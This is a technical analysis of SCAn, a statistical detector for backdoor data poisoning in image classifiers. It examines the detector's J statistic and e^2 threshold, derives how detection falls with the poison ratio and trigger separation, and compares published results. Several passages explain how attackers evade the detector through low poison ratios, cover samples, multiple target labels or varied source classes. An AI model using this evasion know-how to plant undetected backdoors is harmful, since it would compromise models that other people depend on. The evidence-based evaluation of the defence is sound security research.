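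Shi and Drton (2024), in *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models*, review a simple case. They compare a standard normal distribution with a mixture in which a share $p$ of the samples has a different mean $t$, and both $p$ and $t$ are unknown. When there is only one group, the likelihood ratio statistic grows without limit as the sample size $n$ increases, at the rate of $\log\log n$, instead of converging to a chi-squared distribution. Roughly speaking, this is because the statistic is a maximum over all possible positions of the second group, and the number of nearly independent positions grows with the sample size.

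This growth is extremely slow, with $\log\log n$ rising only from 2.1 for 5,000 samples to 2.6 for a million. If this were the only problem, the chi-squared approximation might be tolerable in practice. Shi and Drton cite a simulation study that found that, for samples under 1,000, the statistic for a similar one-dimensional problem is close to chi-squared with two degrees of freedom.

However, $J$ differs from the statistic that they analyze. SCAn assigns each sample entirely to one group, choosing groups that fit the data well, while a true mixture likelihood averages over the two groups to which a sample might belong. This makes $J$ grow much faster. *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (2013) shows that the best split of a single normal group into two removes a fraction $2/\pi$ of the variance in the direction where the group varies most. If $S_\varepsilon$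 is accurate, the variance is 1 in every direction on SCAn's scale, so the split removes about 0.64 per image, the figure in the earlier comparison of class sizes. A clean label with 5,000 images would therefore have a $J$ of at least about 3,200, whereas a chi-squared variable with 512 degrees of freedom would almost always lie between 400 and 620, whatever the sample size.

There are valid ways to test one group against two without comparing labels. Brazzale and Mameli mention the parametric bootstrap, which simulates many samples from a single fitted group and recomputes the statistic for each one. Shi and Drton study a test that fits the two groups on one part of the sample and computes the likelihood-ratio statistic on the rest. If the single-group model is correct, the chance that this statistic exceeds $-2\ln\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$ for any sample size. For $\alpha = 10^{-9}$, this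 threshold is 41.4. But these tests require real representations to follow the assumed normal distribution, and the normality tests by Ma and colleagues cast doubt on that.

SCAn compares labels with each other, which avoids some of this difficulty because a distortion that affects all clean labels equally cancels out. But this also makes $J^*$ a relative measure. A high index means that two groups improve the fit much more for this label than for a typical label. If every label contained two equally distinct groups, no index would be high, even though every $J$ would be.

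### How much confidence the threshold gives

Tang and colleagues state that when $J^*$ exceeds $e^2$, the single-group hypothesis "can be rejected with a confidence" above $1 - 10^{-9}$. This is true for a standard normal variable, which has a probability of about $1.5 \times 10^{-13}$ of falling more than $e^2 \approx 7.389$ standard deviations from its mean. A threshold of 6.1 would be enough for a probability of $10^{-9}$.

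But $J^*$ is not a standard normal variable, even when the values of $J$ are normal, because its denominator is estimated from the same few labels. The index can be large because one label has a high $J$ or because the MAD is small. With ten labels, the MAD is close to zero whenever six of the values lie close together. The first of the six can lie anywhere and the other five must land near it, so the probability falls only as the fifth power of the distance between them. Very large values of $J^*$ are therefore more likely than under a normal distribution, whose tail falls faster than any power.

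If the $J$ values of ten clean labels are independent draws from one normal distribution, the chance that at least one label exceeds $e^2$ is just under 1% by an approximate calculation, or about one in a thousand for each label. This per-label chance is roughly a million times the claimed $10^{-9}$. To reach $10^{-9}$ per label with ten labels, the threshold would have to be above 100.

With three labels, the calculation is exact. The median is the middle value, and the MAD is the smaller of the two gaps between it and the other values. The label across the larger gap exceeds the threshold when that gap is more than 10.96 times the smaller one. This happens for 14.4% of sets of three values drawn from a normal distribution, so about one in seven clean three-label datasets would cause a false alarm.

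With only two labels, the index can never trigger an alarm. The median lies halfway between the two values, so both labels are equally far from it, and the MAD equals that distance. Both indices are therefore 1/1.4826, or 0.674, whether the values are 100 and 101 or 100 and a million, unless the values are identical, in which case the index is 0/0. This is why Tang and colleagues had to show raw $J$ in their test with dogs and fish.

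This source of error disappears as the number of labels grows. With 43 labels, 22 values would have to bunch together by chance to make the MAD very small. The same threshold therefore gives quite different false-alarm rates on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Statisticians call the median-and-MAD rule the Hampel identifier and adjust its cutoff to the number of values. *Contextual Information Retrieval based on Algorithmic Information Theory and Statistical Outlier Detection* (2007) writes the cutoff as $g(N;\alpha)$, chosen so that a clean sample of $N$ values has probability $1-\alpha$ of containing no apparent outlier. The function has no simple formula, so users have to find its values by simulation.

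The MAD is also too small on average in small samples. According to a formula by Park and colleagues, the shortfall is about 8% for ten values, which would raise $J^*$ by about 9%. This bias is easy to correct, but the correction doesn't reduce the random variation in the MAD, which causes most of the false alarms.

All these figures assume that clean labels differ only by random noise. In a real dataset, they also differ because some classes are more varied than others. A class that scores high for this reason will probably score high again after retraining, so repeating the test will not expose the false alarm.

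### Class size, mixed classes and several targets

If a program computes $J$ as a sum, unequal class sizes also inflate the MAD. Suppose class sizes are spread evenly over the GTSRB range, from 250 to 2,250 images, and clean labels score 0.64 per image. The median $J$ is then 800 and the scaled MAD is 474. A label needs a $J$ of about 4,300 to exceed the threshold, which for the smallest class means scoring 17 per image.

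The poisoned class of 250 images from the earlier comparison, with a $J$ of 640, would have an index of 0.34 and look more typical than most clean labels. A clean class can also look poisoned. If nearly all classes have about 500 images and one clean class has 5,000, the large class will score far above the others because of its size alone.

Dividing $J$ by the number of images does not solve the separate problem of mixed classes, such as the MegaFace labels with both baby and adult photographs. The index measures how distinct the groups within a class are, so it cannot show whether an attack produced them. Tang and colleagues even suggest using high indices to find difficult examples in clean data. The gap between the indices of infected labels and those of mixed classes depends on the strength of the attack.

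An attacker can also poison several labels, each with its own trigger. This raises the median and the MAD, which lowers the index of every poisoned label. In the worked example, suppose the attacker also poisons label 2 and raises its $J$ to 3,776, the same value as label 10's. The median rises from 3,240 to 3,256 and the MAD from 40 to 48. Both poisoned labels now have an index of 7.31, just below the threshold, so SCAn reports neither. If the attacker also raises the $J$ of labels 4 and 8 to 3,776, the index of all four poisoned labels falls to 2.94.

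If half of the labels are poisoned at this value, the median falls midway between the highest clean value and the poisoned ones. Each poisoned label then has an index of 0.674, just as in a dataset with two labels. Park and colleagues describe this limit with the breakdown point, the largest share of corrupted values that an estimator can tolerate without becoming arbitrarily wrong. The median and the MAD can tolerate four corrupted values out of ten, or 21 out of 43. The example with four poisoned labels is within this limit, but SCAn misses all of them. Staying within the limit guarantees that the median and the MAD remain finite, but they can still be too large for detection.

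In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned labels were much further from the clean ones than in this example, and SCAn could handle more of them. The misses that began at eight triggers, with clean data equal to 1% of the training set, can't be due to the MAD alone, because very high values for eight of 43 labels increase the MAD by only about a third. More clean data also eliminated the misses for up to 21 labels, which suggests that a poor estimate of $S_\varepsilon$ had reduced the $J$ of some poisoned labels.

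When Tang and colleagues poisoned half of the labels in ILSVRC2012, the model's ordinary accuracy fell from 76.3% to 71.1%, and the attack success rate fell from 99.3% to 58.4%. A model owner might notice the drop in accuracy without any detector. The example with ten labels suggests that an attacker who uses weaker poison might need only two targets, which would do less damage to the model.

### Results with 2% attack images

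Tang and colleagues' main tests used GTSRB, ILSVRC2012 and MegaFace. For each dataset, they trained one clean model and four infected ones, each with a different trigger. The attack images made up 2% of the training set and the cover images 1%. The target label's index was orders of magnitude higher than those of the clean labels on all three datasets. On GTSRB, a 2-by-2-pixel square in the center of the image produced the least distinct groups, but SCAn still detected it. It also detected a cartoon image blended across the whole photograph at 20% strength.

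The margins are so wide that almost any threshold between the clean labels' values of $J$ and the target label's would have given the same verdicts. The results are good evidence that $J$ can separate poisoned labels from clean ones at this poison ratio, but they give little support for choosing $e^2$ as the threshold.

The larger comparison covered 320 models trained on CIFAR-10 as well as the 1,376 GTSRB models. The CIFAR-10 attack used 1,000 attack images and 1,500 cover images, a within-label fraction of about 17% if the attack images were relabeled copies of existing ones. The table gives each method's label-level FPR under TaCT at three levels of TPR.

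| Target labels caught | SCAn, GTSRB | SCAn, CIFAR-10 | Activation clustering, GTSRB | Activation clustering, CIFAR-10 | Neural Cleanse, GTSRB | Neural Cleanse, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.15% | 0% | 77.5% | 21.1% | 95.3% | 92.5% |
| 99% | 0.15% | 0% | 90.6% | 47.8% | 100% | 99.2% |
| 99.5% | 0.19% | 0% | 90.6% | 47.8% | 100% | 99.2% |

With source-agnostic triggers, SCAn and activation clustering both had an FPR of 0% at all three levels on both datasets, while Neural Cleanse flagged 5% to 14% of clean labels. SCAn's advantage over activation clustering in these tests therefore comes entirely from source-specific attacks.

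The table fixes the share of target labels caught and reports the FPR at that share. Each row therefore reflects whatever threshold reaches that share, not SCAn's published threshold. A defender who doesn't know which labels contain poison cannot choose a threshold this way.

We can nevertheless learn something about $e^2$ from the GTSRB figures, assuming that Tang and colleagues varied the threshold on $J^*$. The 1,376 models have 57,792 clean labels between them, so an FPR of 0.15% means that about 87 clean labels exceeded the threshold that caught 95% of target labels. We cannot tell from the published table whether that threshold was below $e^2$. If it was $e^2$ or higher, at least 87 clean labels also exceeded $e^2$, whereas the claimed confidence implies an expected number of 0.00006, so the confidence claim fails on real data. If it was lower, SCAn's published threshold of $e^2$ missed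 at least 5% of target labels, even under favorable conditions with 2% attack images.

The version of SCAn that checks images as they arrive does use $e^2$. It flags an image if the label's index exceeds the threshold and the image belongs to the suspicious group. Tang and colleagues estimate that it needs about 50 attack images to reliably detect further ones. Ma and colleagues consider this a severe drawback, because an attacker could get past an authentication system dozens of times before the index exceeds the threshold. The estimate of 50 does not apply directly to training data. In the online test, half of the 4,000 incoming images contained the trigger, so attack images could quickly become a large share of the target label, whereas 50 poisoned images added to the 5,000 clean ones in a CIFAR-10 class would make up only about 1%.

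## How the statistic falls with the poison ratio

A few dozen poisoned images have little effect on $J$ in a large class, because $J$ depends on the poisoned share of the label as well as on how different the poisoned images look to the network. If the split puts every sample in the right group,

$$J = n\,\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta^2 .$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples with the label and π is the within-label fraction. The separation Δ is the distance between the mean representations of clean and poisoned samples, in units of within-class spread, so $\Delta^2 = (\mu_1-\mu_2)^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2)$.

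### Deriving the relation

$J$ compares the two group means with the mean of the whole label, which is the weighted average $(1-\pi)\mu_1 + \pi\mu_2$. The label mean therefore lies on the line between the two group means, at a distance of $\pi\Delta$ from the clean mean and $(1-\pi)\Delta$ from the poisoned one.

The sum of squared distances from a set of points to any location equals the sum of their squared distances to their own mean, plus the number of points times the squared distance from that mean to the location. For each group, the sum around its own mean appears twice in $J$ with opposite signs and cancels. The clean group leaves $n(1-\pi)(\pi\Delta)^2$ and the poisoned group leaves $n\pi\big((1-\pi)\Delta\big)^2$, which add up to $n\pi(1-\pi)\Delta^2$. In the earlier example with ten samples, two of them poisoned, and means 4 apart, this again gives $10 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 \times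 16 = 25.6$.

The algebra so far is exact for any two groups, whatever their shapes, as long as the program uses plain averages as the means and Δ is the distance between those averages. SCAn's identity estimates leave out part of the shift, so its Δ should include only the part that they keep.

Ma and colleagues reach the same result in an appendix, with the weight written as $n_1n_2/N$ for $n_1$ clean and $n_2$ poisoned samples out of $N$. They say that SCAn computes a weighted Mahalanobis distance and conclude that its effectiveness depends on the share of poison. Their derivation uses the true means instead of the sample averages, so the noise terms do not cancel exactly, and they drop these terms because they are zero on average. With sample averages, chance differences between the group means remain, but in 512 dimensions they add only about 0.1 per image for a class of 5,000.

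The more serious limitation is that the derivation assumes the two groups are known. It implies that $J$ falls to zero as the poison disappears, but even a clean label has a $J$ well above zero.

### What each factor does

When π is small, $1-\pi$ is close to 1 and $J$ per sample is roughly $\pi\Delta^2$, so halving the poisoned share nearly halves it. On average, each poisoned sample contributes $(1-\pi)^2\Delta^2$ and each clean one contributes $\pi^2\Delta^2$. With π at 1% and $\Delta^2 = 25$, that is 24.5 for a poisoned sample and 0.0025 for a clean one, so the total $J$ is close to the number of poisoned samples times $\Delta^2$.

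The weight $\pi(1-\pi)$ peaks at one quarter when half of the label's images are poisoned, then falls. A 5% poison ratio on Tiny ImageNet gives a $\pi$ of 91%, which has the same weight as the 9% from a 1% ratio on CIFAR-10. A program that divides $J$ by $n$ would therefore give both labels the same score for the same $\Delta$. If the program keeps the sum, adding relabelled poison always raises $J$, though by less and less once the poisoned images outnumber the clean ones.

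The statistic depends on the square of the separation Δ, so when π is small, a trigger that doubles Δ compensates for a fourfold drop in the poisoned share. The condition that Tran and colleagues prove for spectral signatures also depends on the poisoned share times the squared distance. Their constant of 6 is large because the condition must hold for any two distributions with bounded variance. For normally distributed groups, a split can find the poison with a much smaller product, and how small depends on the clean label's own score.

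### What a clean label scores

The 0.64 per image that a clean label scores follows from the same relation. Take a single standard normal group and cut it at zero. The upper half has a mean of 0.798 and the lower half a mean of −0.798, so the two halves are 1.596 apart. The saving per sample is then

$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 \times 1.596^2 = \frac{2}{3.1416} \approx 0.64 .$$

(The constant is written as a number because π stands for the within-label fraction here.) An uneven cut saves less. For example, cutting off the top 5% of the group saves only 0.22 per sample, even though those samples are far from the rest.

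*Consistency of Lloyd's Algorithm Under Perturbations* (2023) derives a related constant for SigClust, a test that uses the best two-way split to decide whether data contain more than one cluster. For low-dimensional mixtures, the test is guaranteed to detect multiple clusters when a function of the squared signal-to-noise ratio exceeds 2/π.

The figure of 0.64 depends on $S_\varepsilon$ describing the class correctly. If a clean class's variance in one direction is 50% larger than $S_\varepsilon$ implies, its baseline rises to 0.95.

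The baseline also rises when the class has few samples for its number of dimensions, because some direction will then show extra spread by chance, and SCAn's search can find it. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026) notes that, under mild conditions, every low-dimensional view of the data looks normal if the samples far outnumber the dimensions. This no longer holds with many dimensions. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (2026) cites a proof that purely normal data then contain directions along which the samples resemble non-normal distributions. A clean label can therefore appear to contain two groups.

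A standard result on random matrices, which *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* uses, gives an idea of the size of this effect. In a standard normal sample with $d$ dimensions and $n$ samples, the largest observed variance is about $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$. Cutting the sample in half along that direction saves about

$$0.64\,\big(1+\sqrt{d/n}\big)^2$$

per sample. With 512 dimensions this is 1.1 for a class of 5,000 images and 3.8 for a class of 250. These are approximations for large $d$ and $n$, and the very best split does slightly better. If SCAn's identity estimates vary only in the nine directions in which ten class means can differ, the baseline for 5,000 images is 0.69. For the smallest GTSRB class, with 42 such directions, it would be about 1.3.

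### A worked example with assumed values

Suppose a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 clean images, the attacker adds relabelled images to it, and $\Delta^2$ is 25. Suppose also that the clean labels have a median $J$ of 0.70 per sample and a MAD of 0.05. The median matches the calculation for nine directions, but the MAD is a guess.

The anomaly index is the distance from 0.70 divided by $1.4826 \times 0.05 = 0.074$.

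| Poisoned images | Poison ratio | π | $\pi(1-\pi)\Delta^2$ | $J^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 16.7% | 3.47 | 37 |
| 500 | 1% | 9.1% | 2.07 | 18 |
| 250 | 0.5% | 4.8% | 1.13 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.48 | below the clean baseline |
| 50 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.25 | below the clean baseline |

SCAn reports a label when the label's $J$ per sample exceeds $0.70 + 7.389 \times 0.074 = 1.25$. This takes about 278 poisoned images, or 0.56% of the 50,000 in the dataset. The index falls faster than $J$ per sample because it measures only how far $J$ per sample is above the median. Halving the poisoned images from 500 to 250 reduces $J$ per sample by 45% but the index by 68%.

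The assumed separation is consistent with Tran and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 for two single-pixel triggers without cover samples. Adding the poisoned images moved the label's mean representation by 7.34 units for cars labelled as cats and by 6.19 for planes labelled as birds. This shift equals the poison ratio π times the distance between the clean and poisoned means. If 500 images were poisoned, as in their plots, the distances are 81 and 68 units.

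The clean images' largest standard deviation in any direction was 14.4 units for cats and 16.9 for birds. Δ was therefore at least 5.6 for cats and 4.0 for birds, and $\Delta^2$ was at least 32 and 16. Both bounds use all directions of the representation, so the part of Δ that SCAn's identity estimates keep could be smaller than these bounds.

These measurements also give a rough check of the relation. With distances in raw units, $n\pi(1-\pi)$ times the squared distance is the sum of squares that the poison adds along the line between the two means. This sum is 84% of the squared leading singular value for cats and 81% for birds. Ordinary variation among the images can account for the rest.

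### When the best split no longer isolates the poison

With 100 poisoned images, separating them from the clean ones saves 0.48 per sample, while splitting the clean images in half saves at least 0.64. A procedure that maximizes the saving will therefore split the clean images. The $J$ of the poisoned label does not fall to 0.48, because SCAn never converges to the split that would produce that value.

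This happens even if the procedure starts from the correct group means. For example, if the clean images are centered at 0 and the poisoned ones at 5 along the line through the two means, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, the midpoint is 2.5. About 31 of the 5,000 clean images lie beyond it, so the first pass assigns them to the poisoned group. This lowers that group's mean from 5.0 to 4.5 and the midpoint to 2.24. The next pass puts about 63 clean images in the poisoned group, and the one after that about 108. The midpoint eventually settles near 0.3, where the supposedly poisoned group contains all 100 poisoned images and more than 1,900 clean ones.

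With 250 poisoned images, about 31 clean images are initially grouped with them, but these are too few to shift the mean much, and the cut stays in the gap near 2.3.

*Powerful significance testing for unbalanced clusters* (Keefe and Marron, 2023) shows the same failure with ordinary two-way clustering. Its toy dataset has 60 points in an elongated cloud and two outliers. Separating the outliers removes 33% of the total sum of squares, whereas cutting the cloud in two removes 57%, so the clustering cuts the cloud. In gene measurements from 551 kidney tumors, three tumors form an obvious outlying group in a plot, but clustering the data into two or three groups doesn't isolate them. SCAn reduces the problem by using $S_\varepsilon$ to make an elongated cloud round, but halving a round cloud still saves 0.64.

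Their remedy is to give small clusters more weight in the criterion. Moderate weighting separates the two outliers in the toy example, but full weighting tends to split off one or two extreme points whether or not the data contain clusters. A version of SCAn that weighted small groups more heavily would risk splitting off unusual clean images in the same way.

The poisoned images still raise the saving when the cut runs through the clean images. In the example with 100 poisoned images, all of them fall on the same side of the cut, which raises the saving from 0.64 to about 0.79. If the same increase of 0.15 applies to the median of 0.70, the index is about 2. With 50 images, the increase is about 0.07 and the index is about 1. Many clean labels would have indices this high, and most of the flagged group would be clean, so it would be of little use for finding the poisoned images.

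The example therefore has two kinds of missed attack. Between about 215 and 278 poisoned images, the best split still isolates the poison but the index is below $e^2$, so a lower threshold would catch the attack. Below about 215, the best split runs through the clean images, and the statistic has lost most of the signal before any threshold is applied. Comparing the formula with the clean median of 0.70 would put this boundary at about 148 images. The actual boundary is higher because having all the poison on one side also raises the score of the split through the clean images.

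The limit of 278 depends on the assumed MAD. If the MAD were 0.10, SCAn would need about 420 poisoned images, and if it were 0.025, about 212. The boundary of 215 doesn't depend on the MAD, but it does assume normality, because it comes from counting the clean images that lie beyond the midpoint. If the representations had heavier tails, more clean images would lie there and the boundary would be higher.

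### Why Δ differs between attacks

The table holds Δ fixed while the number of poisoned images changes. In practice the attacker chooses the trigger, the source labels and the cover samples, and all of these affect the representations the network learns.

Cover samples reduce Δ because they shrink the trigger's own contribution to the representation. Yang and colleagues tested an attack called Adap-Blend, which deliberately weakens the separation by using cover samples and a different trigger strength in training than at test time. In the worked example, a drop in Δ from 5 to 4 would raise the number of poisoned images needed for detection from 278 to more than 400.

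Cover samples can also raise the $J$ of the labels they carry, since those labels then contain images with and without the trigger. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Tang and colleagues, 1,500 cover images came from three classes, an average of 500 per class. If the network represented them very differently from the other images of their class, four of the ten labels (the target and these three) would have high values and the MAD would grow. But SCAn had no false alarms in these tests, so the $J$ of the labels with cover images must have stayed below that of nearly all the target labels.

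Poison from several source labels may form several groups, whereas SCAn fits only two in total. Suppose each poisoned image's shift has a part with squared length $T^2$ that comes from the trigger and is the same for all of them, and a part with squared length $s^2$ that comes from its source class. If the source parts point in perpendicular directions and the poison comes equally from $m$ classes, averaging them leaves

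$$\Delta^2 = T^2 + \frac{s^2}{m} .$$

With $T^2 = 15$ and $s^2 = 10$, a single source class gives 25, as in the worked example, and four source classes give 17.5. The index for 500 poisoned images falls from 18 to 10. This simplified model suggests that spreading the poison over more classes helps the attacker only if the source features remain visible in the representations.

Tang and colleagues provide indirect evidence on this point. They poisoned GTSRB without cover samples, taking 200 images from each of one to ten source classes, and then repeated some of the attacks with all the images from a single class. The table shows the share of triggered images from all classes that the model assigned to the target label, averaged over five runs.

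| Attack images | Share of training set | All from one source label | 200 from each source label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5% | 54.6% | 54.6% (1 label) |
| 400 | 1.0% | 56.7% | 69.6% (2 labels) |
| 600 | 1.5% | 59.9% | 74.9% (3 labels) |
| 800 | 2.0% | – | 78.2% (4 labels) |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 63.2% | 83.1% (5 labels) |
| 2,000 | 4.9% | 67.1% | 95.8% (10 labels) |

Spreading the same number of poisoned images over more source labels makes the trigger work on more classes, probably because the trigger is the only thing these images share, so the network learns to rely on it. In the model above, this means $T^2$ grows relative to $s^2$ as the attacker adds source classes, which would offset some or all of the loss from averaging. However, the trigger's effect was measured by misclassification rate, and a higher rate does not establish that Δ is larger. With cover samples, training rewards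 the network for continuing to use source features, so the loss from averaging could be greater.

The column for a single source label is also relevant to whether a network learns rare poison less distinctly. The attack succeeded on more than 99% of triggered images from the source class at every size from 200 to 2,000. Over the same range, the share of triggered images from all classes that the network assigned to the target label rose from 54.6% to 67.1%. The trigger apparently kept gaining influence after the attack was already working, so a high attack success rate at a low poison ratio does not imply that Δ is as large as it is at a high ratio.

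Detectors that examine the trained model offer another hint, because the number of poisoned images can affect them only through what the model learned. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports that such methods generally detect more attacks at higher poisoning rates. At a rate of 10% on CIFAR-10, one of them, MMBD, had a detection accuracy of 98% for an attack that warps images and 66% for one that reduces their color depth, both much higher than at the lower rate in the paper's main tests. This evidence is weaker than a direct measurement of Δ, because a model-level score can weaken without a matching change in the distance between group means.

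If Δ shrinks as the poisoned share falls, $J$ falls faster than in the worked example. If $\Delta^2$ were proportional to π, halving a small share would cut $J$ per sample to about a quarter, and an attack with 250 poisoned images would already score below the clean baseline.

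## Detection measured at low poison ratios

In the newest broad test of SCAn, Yang and colleagues used it as a baseline for their own detector. They ran twelve attacks on three datasets, trained a ResNet-18 (a standard image classifier) on each poisoned set, and gave SCAn 30 clean images per class. They kept only attacks that succeeded on more than 80% of triggered test images.

For each test, the table gives the poison ratio, the corresponding π, and the share of poisoned images that SCAn found. "Missed" means that SCAn either raised no alarm or flagged the wrong label. COMBAT, LC, SIG and BAAT are clean-label attacks, and the first three did not reach 80% success on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet.

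| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1%, π 9%: missed | 5%, π 83%: 95.6% | 1%, π 67%: 99.8% |
| Blended | 1%, π 9%: 96.4% | 1%, π 50%: 99.6% | 1%, π 67%: 96.7% |
| BPP | 1%, π 9%: missed | 1%, π 50%: 98.8% | 1%, π 67%: 99.8% |
| FTrojan | 5%, π 33%: 100% | 5%, π 83%: 99.8% | 5%, π 91%: 99.96% |
| SSBA | 5%, π 33%: 95.9% | 5%, π 83%: 99.6% | 1%, π 67%: 97.1% |
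| WaNet | 5%, π 33%: 90.0% | 1%, π 50%: 99.8% | 1%, π 67%: 98.2% |
| COMBAT | 5%, π 50%: 97.6% | – | – |
| LC | 1%, π 10%: missed | – | – |
| SIG | 1%, π 10%: missed | – | – |
| Adap-Blend | 1%, π 9%: missed | 1%, π 50%: missed | 0.3%, π 38%: missed |
| TaCT | 2%, π 17%: missed | 0.5%, π 33%: missed | 0.2%, π 29%: missed |
| BAAT | 1%, π 10%: missed | 0.1%, π 10%: missed | 0.25%, π 50%: missed |

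On CIFAR-10, SCAn missed seven of the twelve attacks, six of them at a poison ratio of 1%. On Tiny ImageNet, it found at least 96.7% of the poisoned images in all five attacks at 1%. The poison ratio alone therefore does not reliably predict whether SCAn will work.

### How far π and Δ explain the misses

No test has a π between 17% and 29%, so the 30 tests fall into two groups. The next table counts the tests in which SCAn identified the poisoned class.

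| Attacks | π of 17% or less | π of 29% or more |
|---|---|---|
| TaCT, Adap-Blend, BAAT | 0 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
| The other nine | 1 of 5 | 16 of 16 |

For the nine attacks in the second row, π predicts the outcome almost perfectly. BPP shows this most clearly because its poison ratio is 1% on all three datasets. SCAn missed the attack on CIFAR-10, where π is 9%, but found nearly all of the poisoned samples on the other two datasets, where π is 50% and 67%.

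In other cases, the outcome differs even though π is the same. At 1% on CIFAR-100, poisoned images make up half of the target label under both BPP and Adap-Blend, but SCAn found one attack and missed the other. At 1% on CIFAR-10, SCAn found Blended and missed BadNets. This is probably because the network separates some triggers from the clean images more than others, so Δ differs.

TaCT and Adap-Blend use cover samples, which weaken the separation. BAAT's trigger varies from image to image, like the triggers that defeated SCAn in tests by Ma and colleagues. In a plot by Yang and colleagues of BAAT on CIFAR-10, clean and poisoned images overlap. On Tiny ImageNet, BAAT altered half of the target class, which maximizes the weight π(1−π), so more poison would not have made this attack easier to detect.

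The earlier formulas give a rough estimate of how small Δ must be for SCAn to miss poison that makes up half of a label's images. A clean class of 500 images, as on CIFAR-100, scores about 1.3 per image if SCAn's identity estimates vary in 99 directions, and about 2.6 if they vary in all 512. With π at 50%, the poisoned label scores Δ²/4 per image, so a label poisoned by Adap-Blend would score no higher than clean labels if Δ were below 2.3 in the first case or 3.2 in the second.

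On CIFAR-10, SCAn missed BadNets and BPP with 500 relabelled images, even though the worked example gave an index of 18, well above the threshold, for the same number of images and a Δ of 5. If the rest of the example is right, either Δ was below about 3.9 for these attacks or the MAD of the clean labels was more than 2.5 times the assumed value.

The size of the clean reference set could also have contributed. CIFAR-10 had only 300 clean images, fewer than the 512 units in ResNet-18's penultimate layer, while CIFAR-100 had 3,000 and Tiny ImageNet 6,000. SCAn still found all four CIFAR-10 attacks with a ratio of 5%, so 300 clean images can be enough when π is high. But the main comparison doesn't test any attack at more than one ratio on the same dataset, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from π and how much from the reference set.

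Relabelled poison also enlarges the target label as π rises. At 1% on Tiny ImageNet, the label triples from 500 to 1,500 images, and that increase alone raises $J$ if the program computes $J$ as a sum. Label size can't be the whole explanation, because SCAn found COMBAT, which adds no images to its target label, and missed Adap-Blend on CIFAR-100, which doubles its target label.

In all 17 cases where SCAn identified the right class, it flagged almost no clean images (a sample-level FPR of 0.00%), even when it missed a noticeable share of the poisoned ones. SCAn assumes that clean and poisoned images are normally distributed with the same covariance, in which case a cut at the midpoint would misclassify equal shares of each. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, SCAn missed 10% of the poisoned images, so it should also have flagged about 500 clean ones, or 1% of all clean images. The poisoned images apparently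 spread further toward the clean ones than the clean ones do toward them, which conflicts with the shared-covariance assumption.

### Attacks with 20 to 100 poisoned images

An earlier test used much smaller attacks. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, developed a way to estimate how much each training sample contributes to a prediction and compared it with SCAn, at SCAn's published threshold of e², on four poisoned datasets. The values of π in the table assume classes of roughly equal size.

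| Dataset | Poisoned images | Poison ratio | π | Index flagged the poisoned class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 0.4% | No |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.1% | 1.0% | No |
| ImageNet | 100 | 0.008% | about 8% | No |
| EMNIST (handwritten digits) | 6,600 | 2.6% | about 21% | Yes |

Lin and colleagues also examined how well SCAn's split sorted the images, regardless of whether the index had flagged the label. On both CIFAR-10 datasets, the supposedly poisoned group contained many clean images, as expected from the worked example for a π of 1% or less, where the best split divides the clean images. A lower threshold might have flagged the label, but it would not have isolated the poisoned images. With much less poison, no threshold could reliably flag even the label. Two poisoned images in a CIFAR-10 label, a poison ratio of 0.004%, would add at most about 0.01 per image to the label's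 score with Δ at 5, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary variation.

The ImageNet images came from 5,025 sources, mostly individual web paths, and five of those sources were poisoned. When Lin and colleagues ranked the sources by how many of their images SCAn's split selected, they recovered the five poisoned ones without error. The two groups were therefore fairly distinct, although the index stayed below e². This is the best direct evidence of an attack that SCAn missed because of its threshold. However, the ranking could be perfect even if the split was not, because each poisoned source held about 20 poisoned images, while wrongly selected clean images would be scattered over thousands of sources.

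Lin and colleagues explain the failures on CIFAR-10 by citing Tang and colleagues' estimate that SCAn needs about 50 attack images. But one of those failures was on a dataset with exactly 50, and the estimate was for the online version of SCAn, not for training data.

In a follow-up experiment, Lin and colleagues measured how many poisoned images SCAn needed. They left the two models trained on 50 and 20 poisoned images unchanged and gave SCAn additional triggered images to analyze. SCAn began to work well with 104 poisoned images in total for the model trained on 50, and with 300 for the model trained on 20.

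Because the models did not change, the extra images raised π without training the network further on the trigger. The difference between 104 and 300 therefore suggests that the network trained on less poison separated the poison less clearly. If SCAn starts to work at the same value of $\pi(1-\pi)\Delta^2$ in both cases, Δ² for the 20-image model was about 37% of the value for the 50-image model, and Δ about 61%. This is a rough estimate from only two models, but it supports the suspicion that Δ shrinks with the amount of poison.

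In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues combined three attacks of 20 images each, with the trigger in a different place in each attack. SCAn put nearly all 60 poisoned images into one group, again with many clean ones. With more poisoned images, SCAn separated out the clean images but still grouped the three attacks together. This helps detect a poisoned label, because several triggers with the same target can add up to a single second group, but it doesn't help an investigator count the attackers.

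### Where the studies disagree

The results conflict most directly for TaCT on CIFAR-10. Tang and colleagues used 1,000 attack images and 1,500 cover images, and SCAn could detect 99.5% of target labels with no false alarms. Yang and colleagues used the same proportions, 2% attack images and 3% cover images, but SCAn missed the attack.

Both results could be correct, because the figure from Tang and colleagues does not depend on a threshold fixed in advance. If the target label's index was higher than that of every clean label but still below a fixed threshold, SCAn would score perfectly in their test and fail in the newer one. The results may also differ because Tang and colleagues used 1,000 clean reference images and Yang and colleagues used only 300.

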